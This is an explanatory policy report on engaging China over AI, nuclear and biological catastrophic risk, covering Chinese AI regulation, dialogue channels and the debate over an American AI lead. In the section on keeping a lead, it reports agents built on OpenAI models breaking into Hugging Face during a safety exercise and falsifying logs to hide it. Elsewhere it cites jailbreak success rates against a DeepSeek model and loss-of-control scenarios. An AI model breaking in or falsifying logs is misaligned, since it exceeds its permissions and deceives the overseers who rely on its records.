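# Engaging with China to reduce global catastrophic risk: the channels of influence and the evidence for them

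## What engagement means, and who decides in China

Engagement with China on global catastrophic risk means contacting Chinese institutions, researchers or officials in order to change what they, or the outsiders who approach them, know or do. The outsiders are mostly Western governments, scientists, companies, think tanks and foundations. A global catastrophic risk is a possible event that would cause death or damage on a worldwide scale. Most of the debate concerns an engineered pandemic, a nuclear war, or a loss of control of artificial intelligence (AI), in which an AI system acts against human intentions and people cannot stop or correct it. Some outsiders think these risks cannot be reduced much without Chinese cooperation, while others think contact gives away knowledge and brings little in return.

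Few people do this work. *China-related AI safety and governance*, a guide from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, estimates that roughly 100 people worldwide worked full-time in 2021 on coordinating AI safety and governance between China and the West.

Outsiders engage with China for different reasons. An outsider may want to share information, such as a way to test whether an AI system helps people make a pathogen. She may want to persuade an official that a danger is serious, or to reassure him that her own side is not preparing an attack. Governments also bargain, trading one restraint for another, and in a crisis they need to reach someone with authority within the hour. Each aim has its own measure of success. A crisis line can be worth having even if nobody uses it for ten years, but negotiations that produce no agreement in that time have failed. The aims also conflict,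 because reassurance depends on disclosing information that a negotiator has reasons to withhold.

The contact itself runs through six main channels:

- Government talks, or Track 1. American and Chinese officials held a first dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and a new one came out of the two presidents' Beijing summit in May 2026.
- Unofficial talks. In Track 1.5, as USIP (the United States Institute of Peace) defines it, officials take part in an unofficial capacity alongside private experts; in Track 2 nobody at the table represents a government. NTI, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, sees a use for both when official ties are dormant or fraught.
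- Joint research: co-written papers, shared test methods, exchanges of students and staff.
- Company commitments and technical standards: safety pledges by AI developers, and work in the committees that write the tests.
- Public health work: disease surveillance, exchange of samples and data, training in laboratory safety.
- Philanthropy and field-building: grants, fellowships, translation, and salaries for people who study China or a particular risk. Jordan Schneider, who runs the ChinaTalk podcast, ruled out in 2022 that American foundations close to effective altruism could pay mainland scholars to influence Chinese policy. He proposed that donors pay for more China analysts in the United States instead.

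### China's weight in each risk

China has far less AI computing power than the United States, but its models come close to American ones. According to *Geopolitics of AI*, a regularly updated collection of estimates by the research group Epoch AI, 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including Chinese-made chips. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has roughly 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Some of China's chips arrived in breach of American export controls, which limit sales of advanced technology to Chinese users. Epoch's median estimate is that smugglers brought in the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips through 2025, about a third of China's total, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

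Chinese models have nonetheless trailed the American frontier by an average of only seven months since 2023, according to Epoch AI's index of capabilities. Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* (2026) reports that Stanford University's AI Index calls the gap "effectively closed". By either assessment, a safety rule that binds only American companies leaves out developers who can build nearly the same systems.

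*World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), estimates that the nine nuclear-armed states held 12,187 warheads in January 2026. SIPRI estimates that China holds about 620 of these, up from 600 a year earlier, according to Startmag's *Nuclear race, how China, Russia and the USA are leading rearmament*. That is about 5% of the total, but China is modernising its forces faster than any other state. China also claims Taiwan, which the United States may defend. Schneider lists a clash between China and the United States among the more plausible ways for a nuclear war to start this century.

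China matters in biology because of its population and its laboratories, some of which, in Wuhan and Harbin, operate at the highest level of containment. Both SARS and COVID-19 were also first detected there. No single number measures this importance as counts of warheads or chips do in other fields. Outsiders know little about China's biology research community. When Schneider counted American China specialists outside government, he found perhaps three who worked on Chinese biotechnology, and none who studied it as a source of catastrophic risk.

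### Who decides

In *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, Sheehan (2024) traced the clauses of two finished regulations to their sources and found that mid-level officials, academics, engineers, journalists and policy researchers at technology companies supplied most of the content. Xi Jinping and other top leaders give the general direction and act as a backstop for decisions. This differs from the common view abroad that Xi dictates China's AI rules.

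The Chinese Communist Party stands above the government. Its Central Committee issues the documents that guide years of legislation, and the Politburo Standing Committee, a handful of leaders around Xi, holds the real power. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* identifies two of these leaders as particularly involved in AI as of mid-2026. Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, holds positions on the Party commissions for national security and cyberspace, so a warning about AI from the cyberspace bureaucracy can reach the top quickly. Ding Xuexiang oversees economic planning and science and is executive vice premier in the State Council, China's cabinet. Two other vice premiers in the State Council are He Lifeng, who runs the trade negotiations with Washington, and Zhang Guoqing, who oversees industry.

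Five-year plans give ministries their priorities. In *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan*, analysts compared the plan for 2026–2030 with the one before and found that AI safety had gained in standing, without a sharp break from the policy of 2024–25. Below that level, responsibility for AI splits up roughly as follows, on Asia Society's account:

| Body | Its hand in AI |
|---|---|
| Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) | Regulates online content, algorithms and data; clears generative AI services for the public |
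| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Industrial policy and technical standards |
| Ministry of Science and Technology | Research funding; has sometimes sent a vice minister to international AI safety meetings |
| National Development and Reform Commission | Economic planning, investment, computing infrastructure |
| Ministry of Foreign Affairs | Represents China in international talks on AI |
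| Ministry of State Security | Intelligence and threats to the state |
| Ministry of Public Security | Network security and cybercrime |
| People's Liberation Army | Military uses; tracks commercial breakthroughs and reports on them through its own chain |

None of the bodies on this list both specialises in the risks of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time) and has authority over the others. Asia Society calls this an "expertise-authority gap" and finds a version of it in Washington too. Engagement is harder because the people China sends to meet foreigners often cannot commit it to anything. The foreign ministry, for example, lacks the rank, budget and technical staff to direct the other ministries.

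It relies instead on outside experts, whom foreigners can meet most easily. Xue Lan heads an institute for AI governance at Tsinghua University, chairs a national expert committee on the subject and advises the State Council. China presents a network called CnAISDA abroad as its AI safety institute. According to Carnegie Endowment (2025), CnAISDA has raised the standing of the policy entrepreneurs Xue, Fu Ying (a former vice minister of foreign affairs) and Andrew Yao (China's only winner of the Turing Award in computing).

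State-backed technical bodies also provide advice. *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, a survey by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, highlights CAICT, a think tank inside the industry ministry, for its work on evaluating models, and the standards committee TC260 for its safety standards. TC260 published an AI Safety Governance Framework in 2024. Version 2.0, from September 2025, covers loss of control and the misuse of AI for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) cites a version 3.0.

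The armed forces answer to the Party's Central Military Commission, so lessons from how China makes AI rules may not apply to them. A professor with good contacts at the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), for example, has no obvious way to influence nuclear planning.

### From a professor's proposal to a regulation

The best-documented example of how an idea moves through this system is the algorithm registry, a government file in which companies must describe certain algorithms they run. Sheehan traced the earliest public call for one to 2016, after a student had died following bogus medical treatment that he found through an advertisement on Baidu, the Chinese search engine. At a forum of internet policy experts, the legal academic Liu Deliang argued that without a registry, neither regulators nor the public could know whether Baidu had tampered with its results for money. He kept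 campaigning for years, and in 2019 he told the newspaper *Legal Daily* that companies should have to disclose their algorithms.

Meanwhile, the Party had begun to worry about recommendation algorithms. The news app Toutiao let an algorithm choose what each reader saw, which took that choice away from editors whom the Party could hold responsible. In September 2017 the website of the *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper, attacked such algorithms on three consecutive days. The CAC disciplined the company and, in early 2019, asked an industry alliance to set up a committee to study recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. In December 2020 both topics appeared in a Central Committee outline of legal work for the next five years. Sheehan counts this as a success for the CAC, which had pushed the issue up the hierarchy until the Party leadership adopted it. The outline did not prescribe a remedy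 or mention the registry.

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) knows a great deal about controlling content and much less about the technology, so it consults widely when drafting regulations. A single regulation may involve more than a hundred experts, some of whom only comment while others write parts of the text. Each CAC bureau tends to consult people its head already knows. The draft then goes to the other bureaus and ministries, out for public comment, and back to the ministries. The CAC published its draft rules on recommendation algorithms in August 2021 and signed the final version with three other agencies that December. The rules require a company whose algorithm can sway public opinion or mobilise people to file a description of it within ten working days of starting the service.

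During the consultations, one expert pointed to New York City, which had just published a directory of the algorithms its own agencies used. This was the closest a foreign idea came to the text, and it got there because a Chinese adviser thought it useful, without any foreigner needing to take part. Outsiders can mostly have influence in this way, through the reading, contacts and comparisons that advisers draw on when a bureau consults them, some months before a draft appears. By the time a text reaches the Party leadership or the diplomats, much less of it can be changed.

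The idea also changed as it moved from New York to China. New York's directory lets citizens see what their government does with algorithms, while China's registry lets the government, and to a lesser degree the public, see what companies do with them. So an outsider can have influence in China without getting the result she hoped for.

### Telling influence from coincidence

Claims for engagement are seldom stated in a form that anyone could check. Founders Pledge's *Theories of Change for Track II Diplomacy*, a guide for donors, criticizes public discussions of unofficial dialogue for citing trust and common ground without explaining how either leads a state to act differently. One remedy is process tracing, which tests a causal claim about a single case by checking each step the claim implies. If outsiders changed a Chinese policy, the contact should have come before the change, the idea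 should have travelled by a traceable route, conduct and not only wording should have changed, and no domestic explanation should account for the result better.

Timing is the easiest of these to satisfy and is the weakest evidence of influence. In May 2020 the research institute of Tencent, the company behind WeChat, proposed the term "deep synthesis" as a milder replacement for "deepfake". State media had never used it. In January 2022 the CAC put it in the title of a draft regulation. The term is so unusual that it is hard to believe the drafters came up with it independently. Even so, Sheehan could not establish how it got there. Tencent's lobbyists may have pressed for it, or officials may have picked it up from policy discussion. A foreign visitor's influence will usually be even harder to trace than that of a giant company inside China, so failing to find a route is weak evidence that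 there was no influence.

Sometimes the route is visible. The rules that created the registry also require companies to protect workers whose schedules are set by an algorithm, an unusual concern for an internet censor. Advisers who had helped with the drafting told Sheehan that this requirement came from a September 2020 magazine exposé about food couriers who ran red lights, and died, trying to meet an app's delivery times. The outcry was enormous, and within a year the State Council and then the CAC had responded.

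The delivery platforms also changed their conduct. An engineering manager at one of them, possibly Meituan, said that adjusting the algorithm had become a top priority. Meituan, which forms a near-duopoly with Ele.me, declared in its filing that it calculates four delivery times and uses the longest. It is less clear whether couriers are better off, and anecdotal evidence suggests that the work is still gruelling.

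Official texts can mislead on this point in both directions. When regulators took on chatbots in 2023, they did not change the written procedure for the registry, but they began to withhold acceptance until a model satisfied them, which turned a filing system into something close to a licensing system. Conversely, mentions of extreme risk can disappear as a text becomes more authoritative. IAPS noted that an early draft of a TC260 standard for generative AI mentioned deception by AI systems and the production of biological weapons as long-term risks, and that the first draft of the more authoritative national standard based on it did not.

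Most claims of foreign influence become harder to defend when one looks for a domestic explanation. The sociologists behind the courier story had built on the work of American scholars, including Nick Seaver, so a foreign idea did move towards Chinese law, though very indirectly. But courier deaths and public anger are enough to explain the clause without Seaver. The registry is similar. Chinese authorities have long kept registers of many things, from construction projects to the colour of cars, and the CAC had opened one for blockchains in 2019, so it had little need to take the idea from New York.

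Broader shifts in policy raise the same problem. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) attributes the swings between control and growth since 2017 to how China's leaders see their country's technological and economic position. A dialogue that happens to precede a swing towards control will look effective whether or not it was. Nearly every Chinese policy has some domestic interest behind it, so it is usually more useful to ask whether domestic pressures explain the particular clause, its wording and its date as well as the foreign contact does. Outsiders may also have hastened or shaped a measure that Chinese officials wanted anyway, which is a smaller claim and often easier to support.

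## The case for engagement, broad and narrow

Almost everyone who favours engagement with China starts from the observation that a dangerous technology can harm people far from the country that built it. They disagree about how much contact this justifies. The broad view is that outsiders should build relationships with many kinds of Chinese scientists, companies and officials, and start before a crisis forces them to. The narrow view is that outsiders should talk only about dangers that plainly threaten both sides, disclose nothing sensitive, and keep competing on everything else.

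### The broad case

Todd and Tse (2018), in *Improving Sino-Western coordination on global catastrophic risks and other key problems*, made the broad case as career advice for effective altruists, people who try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. They argued that China has a part in nearly every global danger. For example, it is North Korea's largest trading partner, which gives it unusual influence in any nuclear crisis there. Yet few Westerners understand the country. In 2013, about 61,000 students at American colleges were learning Chinese, compared with about 198,000 learning French.

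The review, now titled *Improving China-Western coordination on global catastrophic risks*, recommends a small group of specialists, with at least ten people who have each spent three years or more studying these subjects or living in China. Perhaps four would work on AI, two on biological risk and two on foreign relations. Todd and Tse thought that knowledge was scarcer than money, so they preferred a few strong connections with Chinese experts to mass outreach. Much of this argument would hold even if engagement achieved nothing, because a government that only wants to compete with China also needs people who understand it.

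The current guide from 80,000 Hours adds an economic argument. A country that makes its AI safer bears all the drawbacks, such as slower progress at home, while the rest of the world gets most of the benefit. Economists call this a global public good, and countries tend to supply too little of it. Countries that hope to be first with a powerful system have a further reason to neglect safety. 80,000 Hours cites the protection of the ozone layer as evidence that countries can overcome this problem with enough effort.

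In a 2019 talk, Tse sorted the shared dangers of AI into accidents, misuse and racing. His example of racing was the Uber self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. He said engineers had switched off its emergency braking because oversensitive brakes would have made them look bad next to their competitors. He expected countries to cooperate more as AI grows more powerful, since they would share larger gains and larger dangers. Shared interests alone don't guarantee cooperation, because two countries can want the same outcome and each leave the other to bring it about. Tse's answer was common knowledge, meaning that each side has to know that the other also sees the danger of a race. He proposed joint workshops, shared safety benchmarks and common rules on when to withhold research. His most ambitious idea was that leading laboratories adopt a promise in OpenAI's charter to stop competing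 with a safety-minded project that is close to building human-level AI and to help it instead.

The argument for starting early is that relationships take years to build. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) looked at past attempts to share technology that keeps nuclear weapons safe from accident or unauthorised use. Earlier contact helped the United States and the Soviet Union cooperate, while a lack of it held back cooperation with China and Pakistan, even though circumstances were otherwise favourable. RAND infers that some engagement on AI now may be worth having in case the United States wants to cooperate later. These are only a few cases, but they are closer to the problem than most analogies in this debate.

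Early contact also looks inexpensive. Founders Pledge puts the usual cost of one session of unofficial dialogue at $100,000 to $300,000. The return is very uncertain, and 80,000 Hours expects the typical person who works on China–Western coordination to have little impact. To have a large impact, someone would need to be in the right place when decisions are made and push them in the right direction. AI would also have to turn out as consequential as people fear, and the coordination problem would have to be solvable but unlikely to be solved without their help. 80,000 Hours also warns that failed attempts can do harm, which makes such a long shot less attractive. For instance, someone who takes a safety job at a Chinese AI company may only speed up the company's work.

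### How unofficial talks could reduce risk

Founders Pledge gives the most detailed account of how contact might change what a state does. The account covers Track 2 talks, which are unofficial, although participants on both sides usually brief their governments afterwards. Founders Pledge funds such talks, so it has a stake in whether they work, but it claims only to show how they could work.

One purpose of engagement is to correct mistaken fears. A state that arms itself out of insecurity may look to its rival as if it is preparing to attack, and if the rival arms in turn, both end up less safe. A dialogue could interrupt this if a participant learned something true about the other side's intentions and briefed officials at home, who then lowered their estimate of the threat and changed their plans. Founders Pledge cites Biopreparat, part of the Soviet biological weapons programme, as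 an example of the danger. After the United States renounced biological weapons and signed the treaty banning them, Soviet decision-makers apparently suspected a trick and expanded their own work. Founders Pledge suggests that exchanges between experts might have prevented this.

Its own evidence gives some reason for doubt. Ken Alibek, who defected from the Soviet biological weapons programme, wrote that the Soviets remained certain of an American weapons effort even though their spies could find no proof of one. People who reason this way will probably discount a scientist's reassurances too. Dialogue is therefore most likely to fail at the step where officials have to believe what they hear. Chinese delegates at one set of nuclear talks said that China would not make nuclear threats over Taiwan, but such a statement is easy to make whether or not it is true. Founders Pledge recommends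 checking claims against satellite images and against what people say in other dialogues. This works less well for software, which leaves fewer visible traces than missiles do.

Unofficial participants can also do work that diplomats lack the time or technical knowledge to do. They can look for technical solutions, draft possible terms, and suggest ideas that would embarrass a government if it proposed them formally and was refused. At the Pugwash conferences, where Western and Soviet scientists met during the Cold War, participants proposed sealed seismic detectors as an alternative to sending inspectors to look for secret nuclear tests. The Limited Test Ban Treaty did not use the detectors, but two senior American officials credited the idea with helping to break the deadlock.

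All of this depends on officials using the work, and they may not want it. *Advancing U.S.-China Coordination amid Strategic Competition*, a brief by the Washington think tanks CSIS and the Brookings Institution, reports that participants on both sides see less demand from their governments for new ideas than before. Founders Pledge cites one statistical study in which official mediation worked about 1.2 times as well when unofficial talks accompanied it. It treats the result as weak evidence because disputes that attract unofficial talks may differ from the rest in other ways.

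Dialogues also train people. After several years of meetings, a participant knows both the technology and her foreign counterparts, and a government short of such people may hire or consult her. She can then tell officials when they are misreading a Chinese statement. But the same experience may keep her from being hired. 80,000 Hours warns that a long stay in China, or close contact with Chinese nationals, could make an American security clearance harder to get. Chinese participants also take a professional risk, CSIS reports, if they propose something that looks like a departure from the Party's line.

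A change of president or a quarrel over Taiwan can end official talks at once, but unofficial contacts may survive. A former American policymaker gave Founders Pledge an example from 2020. Parts of the Chinese military believed the United States was about to attack in the South China Sea, and Chinese officials signalled their alarm through Track 2 and Track 1.5 talks. The message reached the Pentagon, whose leaders telephoned their Chinese counterparts to say no attack was coming. This account comes from one unnamed person, and the reassurance still went through an official line.

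Unofficial contacts may not be available in a future crisis. According to CSIS, Chinese experts fear interrogation at the American border and Americans fear detention in China, so many meetings have moved online or to third countries. Personal ties are weaker than they were before 2017, and Chinese experts now spend more of their time on countries where Beijing sees better prospects. If the tensions that end official talks also weaken unofficial contact, it is a less reliable backup than it appears.

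The Founders Pledge guide considers dialogue the most promising way to influence closed political systems. Foreign donors cannot easily pay for policy advocacy in China, where the law restricts foreign funding and officials may suspect an influence operation. But they can invite eminent scientists and former officials to meetings, and those people can relay concerns to decision-makers at home. If one side keeps bringing long research reports and the other brings nothing, embarrassment may also prompt the second side to start its own research.

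The concern is most likely to get lost after the scientist returns home, where colleagues may dismiss it as a foreign idea. Founders Pledge proposes to reduce this risk by finding donors in neutral countries and by asking Chinese participants what they think of a problem instead of telling them what to do about it. It also draws on the historian Matthew Evangelista, who found that centralised power sometimes helped Pugwash because a Soviet leader who adopted an idea could overrule his military. Founders Pledge is unsure how far this applies to China. Matt Sheehan's research on how China's AI rules developed suggests that ideas move more slowly there, through advisers and mid-level officials, at least in civilian regulation.

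### The narrow case

In his talk, Tse left industrial espionage and civil-military fusion, China's policy of moving technology between companies and the armed forces, for another day. Supporters of narrow engagement start with these two issues. Singer (2024) called for "carefully scoped" contact between two countries that do not trust each other in *How the UK Should Engage China at AI's Frontier*. Neither country wants a terrorist to build a biological weapon with AI, and neither wants a system that deceives its own developers, whoever made it. Singer took three proposals from a statement by Chinese and Western scientists: arrangements for safety authorities to convene in an emergency, a framework to stop the development of models above certain levels of risk, and funding for independent research on how to verify developers' safety evaluations.

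Singer judged that these proposals would reveal little and were unlikely to strengthen China's offensive capabilities. He also wanted Britain to assess how any technical exchange would affect Chinese AI, and to avoid some subjects, such as China's requirement that AI-generated content reflect socialist values. The framework for stopping dangerous models is narrow in subject, but a government that stopped a company from finishing a powerful model would be giving up a lot.

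Knight and Singer (2026), in *America and China Can Make AI Safer*, offer a working rule: share how to look for dangers, and keep back what the search turns up. Applied to particular kinds of work, the rule gives roughly this division:

| Work | Open to discussion | Off-limits |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave | How to set up experiments, test on a larger scale and use other models as testers | The specific tactics that succeed |
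| Laboratory studies of whether AI helps people make dangerous substances | Laboratory security and harmless stand-ins for dangerous experiments | The methods for drawing help out of the model, and the exact knowledge that would make it unsafe |
| Safeguards | Content filters, usage restrictions and other controls outside the model | Anything that requires access to the model's inner workings |

Knight and Singer appeal to American self-interest. They cite US government research in which a 2025 model from the Chinese company DeepSeek accepted malicious instructions 12 times as often as leading American models. Standard tricks for getting around a model's safety controls produced harmful answers 94% of the time, versus 8% for comparable American models. Newer models may do better or worse, but a criminal in the United States can use a poorly protected Chinese model as easily as a criminal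 in China can.

Method and content are hard to separate. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, a Carnegie Endowment commentary, Sheehan (2026) supports a modest programme that he calls "AI safety in parallel", and he accepts that learning to test for a capability can come close to learning to build it. His rule of thumb is that the United States should want even its adversaries to adopt a technique that makes a model 25% safer and 2% more capable. That is sensible, but people will seldom have such figures before they decide whether to share a technique. RAND warns that many safety technologies have other uses. Founders Pledge gives the example of training models on human feedback, which may make them safer and certainly makes them more useful.

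CSIS uses historical examples to defend narrow engagement. The United States and the Soviet Union worked together against smallpox because each gained from it. Travellers kept bringing the disease into the Soviet Union from India and Pakistan, while the Americans were paying for a vaccine that sometimes had severe side effects. CSIS also describes cooperation with very little contact. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Washington and Beijing blamed each other for the disease, yet both gave substantial support to Gavi, an international vaccine alliance, without either having to join a programme that the other led.

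### Where the two camps part

The narrow agenda covers accidents and misuse but does little about racing. A company under pressure to release its model first will feel the same pressure after its government has shared information on red-teaming. People who see the race as the main danger therefore tend to want a broader agreement. Brundage and Werner (2025), in *America First Meets Safety First*, urged President Trump to strike an "AI deal" with China, and some proposals would trade chips for safety promises.

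Knight and Singer instead want a small, stable conversation kept apart from the rest of the relationship. They say the 2024 Geneva talks failed because the Americans sent technical experts while the Chinese sent diplomats more concerned with foreign policy and chip controls. Separation would also address an American worry, described by CSIS, that Beijing uses Washington's wish for cooperation to win concessions elsewhere. But Beijing has to accept the separation, and its choice of delegates in Geneva suggests it may not. CSIS doubts that coordination will develop from the bottom up. It wants both leaders to set priorities and use summits to make their bureaucracies act, which would tie even a narrow conversation to the wider politics.

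Supporters of narrow engagement see no contradiction in talking to China about safety while restricting chip exports to it. CSIS says that coordination does not rule out competitive measures. Others think the restrictions hinder engagement. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that US-China competition, including American efforts to slow Chinese AI, has impeded an international safety framework. *Op-Ed: For AI Safety, It's Time to Align With China* (2026) summarises the journalist Sebastian Mallaby's argument that chip bans are the wrong battlefield and that Washington should work with Beijing.

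Someone could support wide scientific contact with China and still oppose selling it chips, so the two disputes are separate in principle. They overlap in practice because American trade restrictions also apply to possible partners. 80,000 Hours notes that the restrictions cover the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which is particularly active in promoting international cooperation on AI safety.

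The camps also disagree about trust. Tse wanted more dialogue partly to build it. Founders Pledge thinks trust matters because it affects how suspicious a state is initially and how heavily it weighs new information. It does not rely on the popular theory that contact between groups reduces prejudice. A 2006 review of many studies found a modest negative correlation between contact and prejudice (r = −0.215), but it is unclear whether the effect carries over to conflicts between states, whose interests may really clash. Contact can also lower trust if it shows that the other side is lying.

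Supporters of narrow engagement think that cooperation can begin without trust. ITIF (2025), a technology policy think tank, says that the two countries can work together on technical safety without shared laws or aligned regulation. The smallpox campaign supports this view, since the United States and the Soviet Union were enemies throughout. However, CSIS observes that every major issue the United States and China negotiated effectively in the past 45 years was handled by empowered officials who had taken time to get to know each other. Together with RAND's nuclear cases, this suggests that governments can start without trusting each other, but that their negotiators probably need to know each other a little. This is a reason to build a few relationships early, even if the agenda stays narrow.

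## The case for keeping a lead and limiting contact

Some people who accept that AI endangers both countries still think the United States should prioritize staying ahead of China over engaging with it. Few of them want to end talks altogether. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, Chris McGuire proposes a dialogue limited to safety, together with a "maximum pressure" campaign of tighter export controls. McGuire, now at the Council on Foreign Relations, led policy on AI and China in President Biden's National Security Council and earlier worked on arms control with Russia.

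The case has four premises: Beijing's aims differ too much from Washington's for both to hold back; Beijing uses talks mainly to get export controls loosened; a lead gives the leader time to make AI safe; and a rival agrees to terms because it is weaker, not out of goodwill. The main advocates accept different combinations of these premises and contradict each other on the value of a lead.

### Beijing's aims

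McGuire grants that both countries would suffer if a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, and that dealing with such risks will eventually require cooperation. But he thinks Beijing worries more about falling further behind the United States than about what terrorists might do with a dangerous model, so it will refuse any limit that slows its efforts to catch up.

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from the company that makes Claude, focuses more on what the Chinese Communist Party would do with a lead. Authoritarian governments have always needed people to carry out surveillance and repression, and powerful AI could remove that need. In Xinjiang, security agencies already combine facial recognition, biometric records and monitored communications. The Chinese military has bought DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. On this view, a joint slowdown that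 let China catch up would be a loss even if every AI system worked as intended.

Bill Drexel and Hannah Kelley gave a different reason in 2023, arguing from China's record of technological accidents that carelessness there could start an AI catastrophe. That is a reason to slow China down, but also to help its laboratories become more careful, so it supports limiting contact only if contact would not help. The worst known AI accident since then was American. Nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise and tried to hide it by falsifying logs, according to the broadcaster VOA. Chinese companies may have had similar accidents and kept quiet about them, but an American lead would not protect against accidents at American companies.

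McGuire's point about priorities also applies to Washington. The Standard's *China state newspaper blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* reports that after Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower AI development in September 2026, President Trump answered that "whoever wins AI wins". If both governments put winning first because each fears the other, their rivalry is part of the obstacle to restraint. Anthropic's worry about repression would remain even if the rivalry eased.

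### What Beijing wants from talks

McGuire's main evidence is that China complained about chip controls at the 2024 Geneva talks. He also says China has a poor record of keeping arms-control commitments. He writes that leading Chinese military strategists describe arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and that they think Soviet concessions to the United States contributed to the Soviet decline.

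A single meeting is weak evidence, because any country under export controls would probably complain about them at a first meeting, whether or not it cared about safety. It would be stronger evidence if Beijing refused to act on safety until Washington eased the controls. But by November 2026 Beijing had agreed to a channel for warning of serious AI incidents. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

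McGuire can reply that neither step limits what China builds. According to VOA, he said after the September summit that its modest results might be close to the most the relationship would allow. But he also thought talks could help both governments understand the risks and build some confidence, which is more than one would expect if talks served only to win concessions.

### How large the lead is

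Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models trail American ones by an average of seven months. It combines results on many standard tests into one score, then measures the time between the release of an American model and the release of the first Chinese model to match its score. McGuire put the gap at eight months in spring 2026 but didn't explain how he measured it. Anthropic puts it at "at least several months" and calls such estimates uncertain, while Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* puts it at "several months or more". Of these sources, only Stanford's AI Index describes the gap as effectively closed.

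These figures cover only released models and the skills the tests measure. The real lead may be larger, because American companies hold some models back. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic gave only selected partners access to Mythos Preview, which can find software flaws and combine them into attacks without human help. Chinese companies also train models on the outputs of American ones, a practice called distillation. A model trained this way may do better on familiar tests than on new problems.

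McGuire thinks that much tighter controls could extend the American lead to 18 or 24 months. Anthropic wants a lead of 12 to 24 months. Both believe that Chinese companies are held back mainly by a lack of computing power, and that they have kept up by smuggling chips, renting them through the cloud and distilling American models. According to an analysis Anthropic cites, Huawei's chip output equals 4% of Nvidia's in total processing power in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Anthropic also cites a study's estimate that tighter restrictions would give the United States about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector.

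Mallaby, by contrast, argues that the controls have failed, according to The Wire China. The size of the gap cannot settle this, since nobody knows how far China would have got without the controls. But McGuire gives no calculation for his forecast, and there is some reason to doubt it. On Epoch's figures, the United States already has about seven times China's computing power and leads by about seven months. Going from seven times to 11 would not obviously double or triple that lead, though the comparison is rough because the two ratios come from different counts. Stopping distillation might matter more than the extra computing power.

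### What the lead buys

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, thinks spending "an extra year or two" on making models behave as intended, before they reach critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the risk of disaster. A lead of seven or eight months is too short for that. If American companies stopped for a year while Chinese companies kept their old pace, China would be ahead before the year ended. In practice the lead might last longer, because companies that rely on copying American models would slow down when there was less to copy. A 24-month lead could cover a full two-year delay, though little or none of the lead would remain.

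A lead of a few months can still help against particular dangers. Anthropic reports that Firefox's developers, using Mythos Preview, fixed more security bugs in April 2026 than in all of 2025. Anthropic is describing its own product, but the example shows how defenders could use a lead to repair flaws before an attacker has a model that can find them. A lead helps less with power grids and water systems. According to *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), their software can go without repairs for years or even decades.

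For a lead over China to make AI safer, someone also has to use the extra time for safety work. Several American companies share that lead, and one that pauses alone loses ground first to its American competitors. Amodei therefore wants companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. He says this would need government support because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. The US government has shown little enthusiasm. Trump said in September 2026 that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

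The argument for keeping a lead can therefore work against the safety measures that are supposed to justify that lead. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes technology companies using the race with China to argue for less regulation. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* offers a guess that the next rules safety advocates want, outside audits and checks on chip locations, would add a burden of perhaps 1%. If that guess is even roughly right, the United States could adopt such rules and keep nearly all of its lead.

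### Whether strength brings agreement

McGuire sees three ways to change Beijing's mind. Washington could loosen its controls and hope China keeps its promises, wait for an AI crisis frightening enough to change Chinese priorities, or widen its AI lead. He prefers the last option. He expects that if China were far behind and afraid of American AI, it would accept an agreement that limited the United States only modestly. He also expects China would comply, because better American models would help the United States detect cheating. In the meantime, the United States could write its preferred AI rules and then press China to adopt them, he told Politico, according to Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue*.

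McGuire's own historical example is a poor fit for the claim that a lead produces agreements. He says nuclear talks between Washington and Moscow produced nothing substantive until the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, and that nine months later the two countries had signed a hotline agreement and a limited test ban. But the United States had already been far ahead in nuclear weapons for years without results. The talks succeeded after both governments had come close to a nuclear war. This suggests that fear of a shared disaster does more to produce agreements than one side's superiority.

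It is also unclear why a country with a two-year lead would agree to limit itself. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib argue that China will not accept a deal to slow AI that leaves it permanently in second place. They would use the threat of throttling to get a deal that binds both countries. Their approach also relies on pressure, but Washington would have to give up some of its advantage in return.

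Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect a rival that is falling far behind to attack. They are an AI safety researcher, a former chief executive of Google and the then head of the data company Scale AI. They call their scheme Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that saw a rival close to building superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks, would have two reasons to intervene. The system might escape control, or it might stay under control and leave other states at its owner's mercy.

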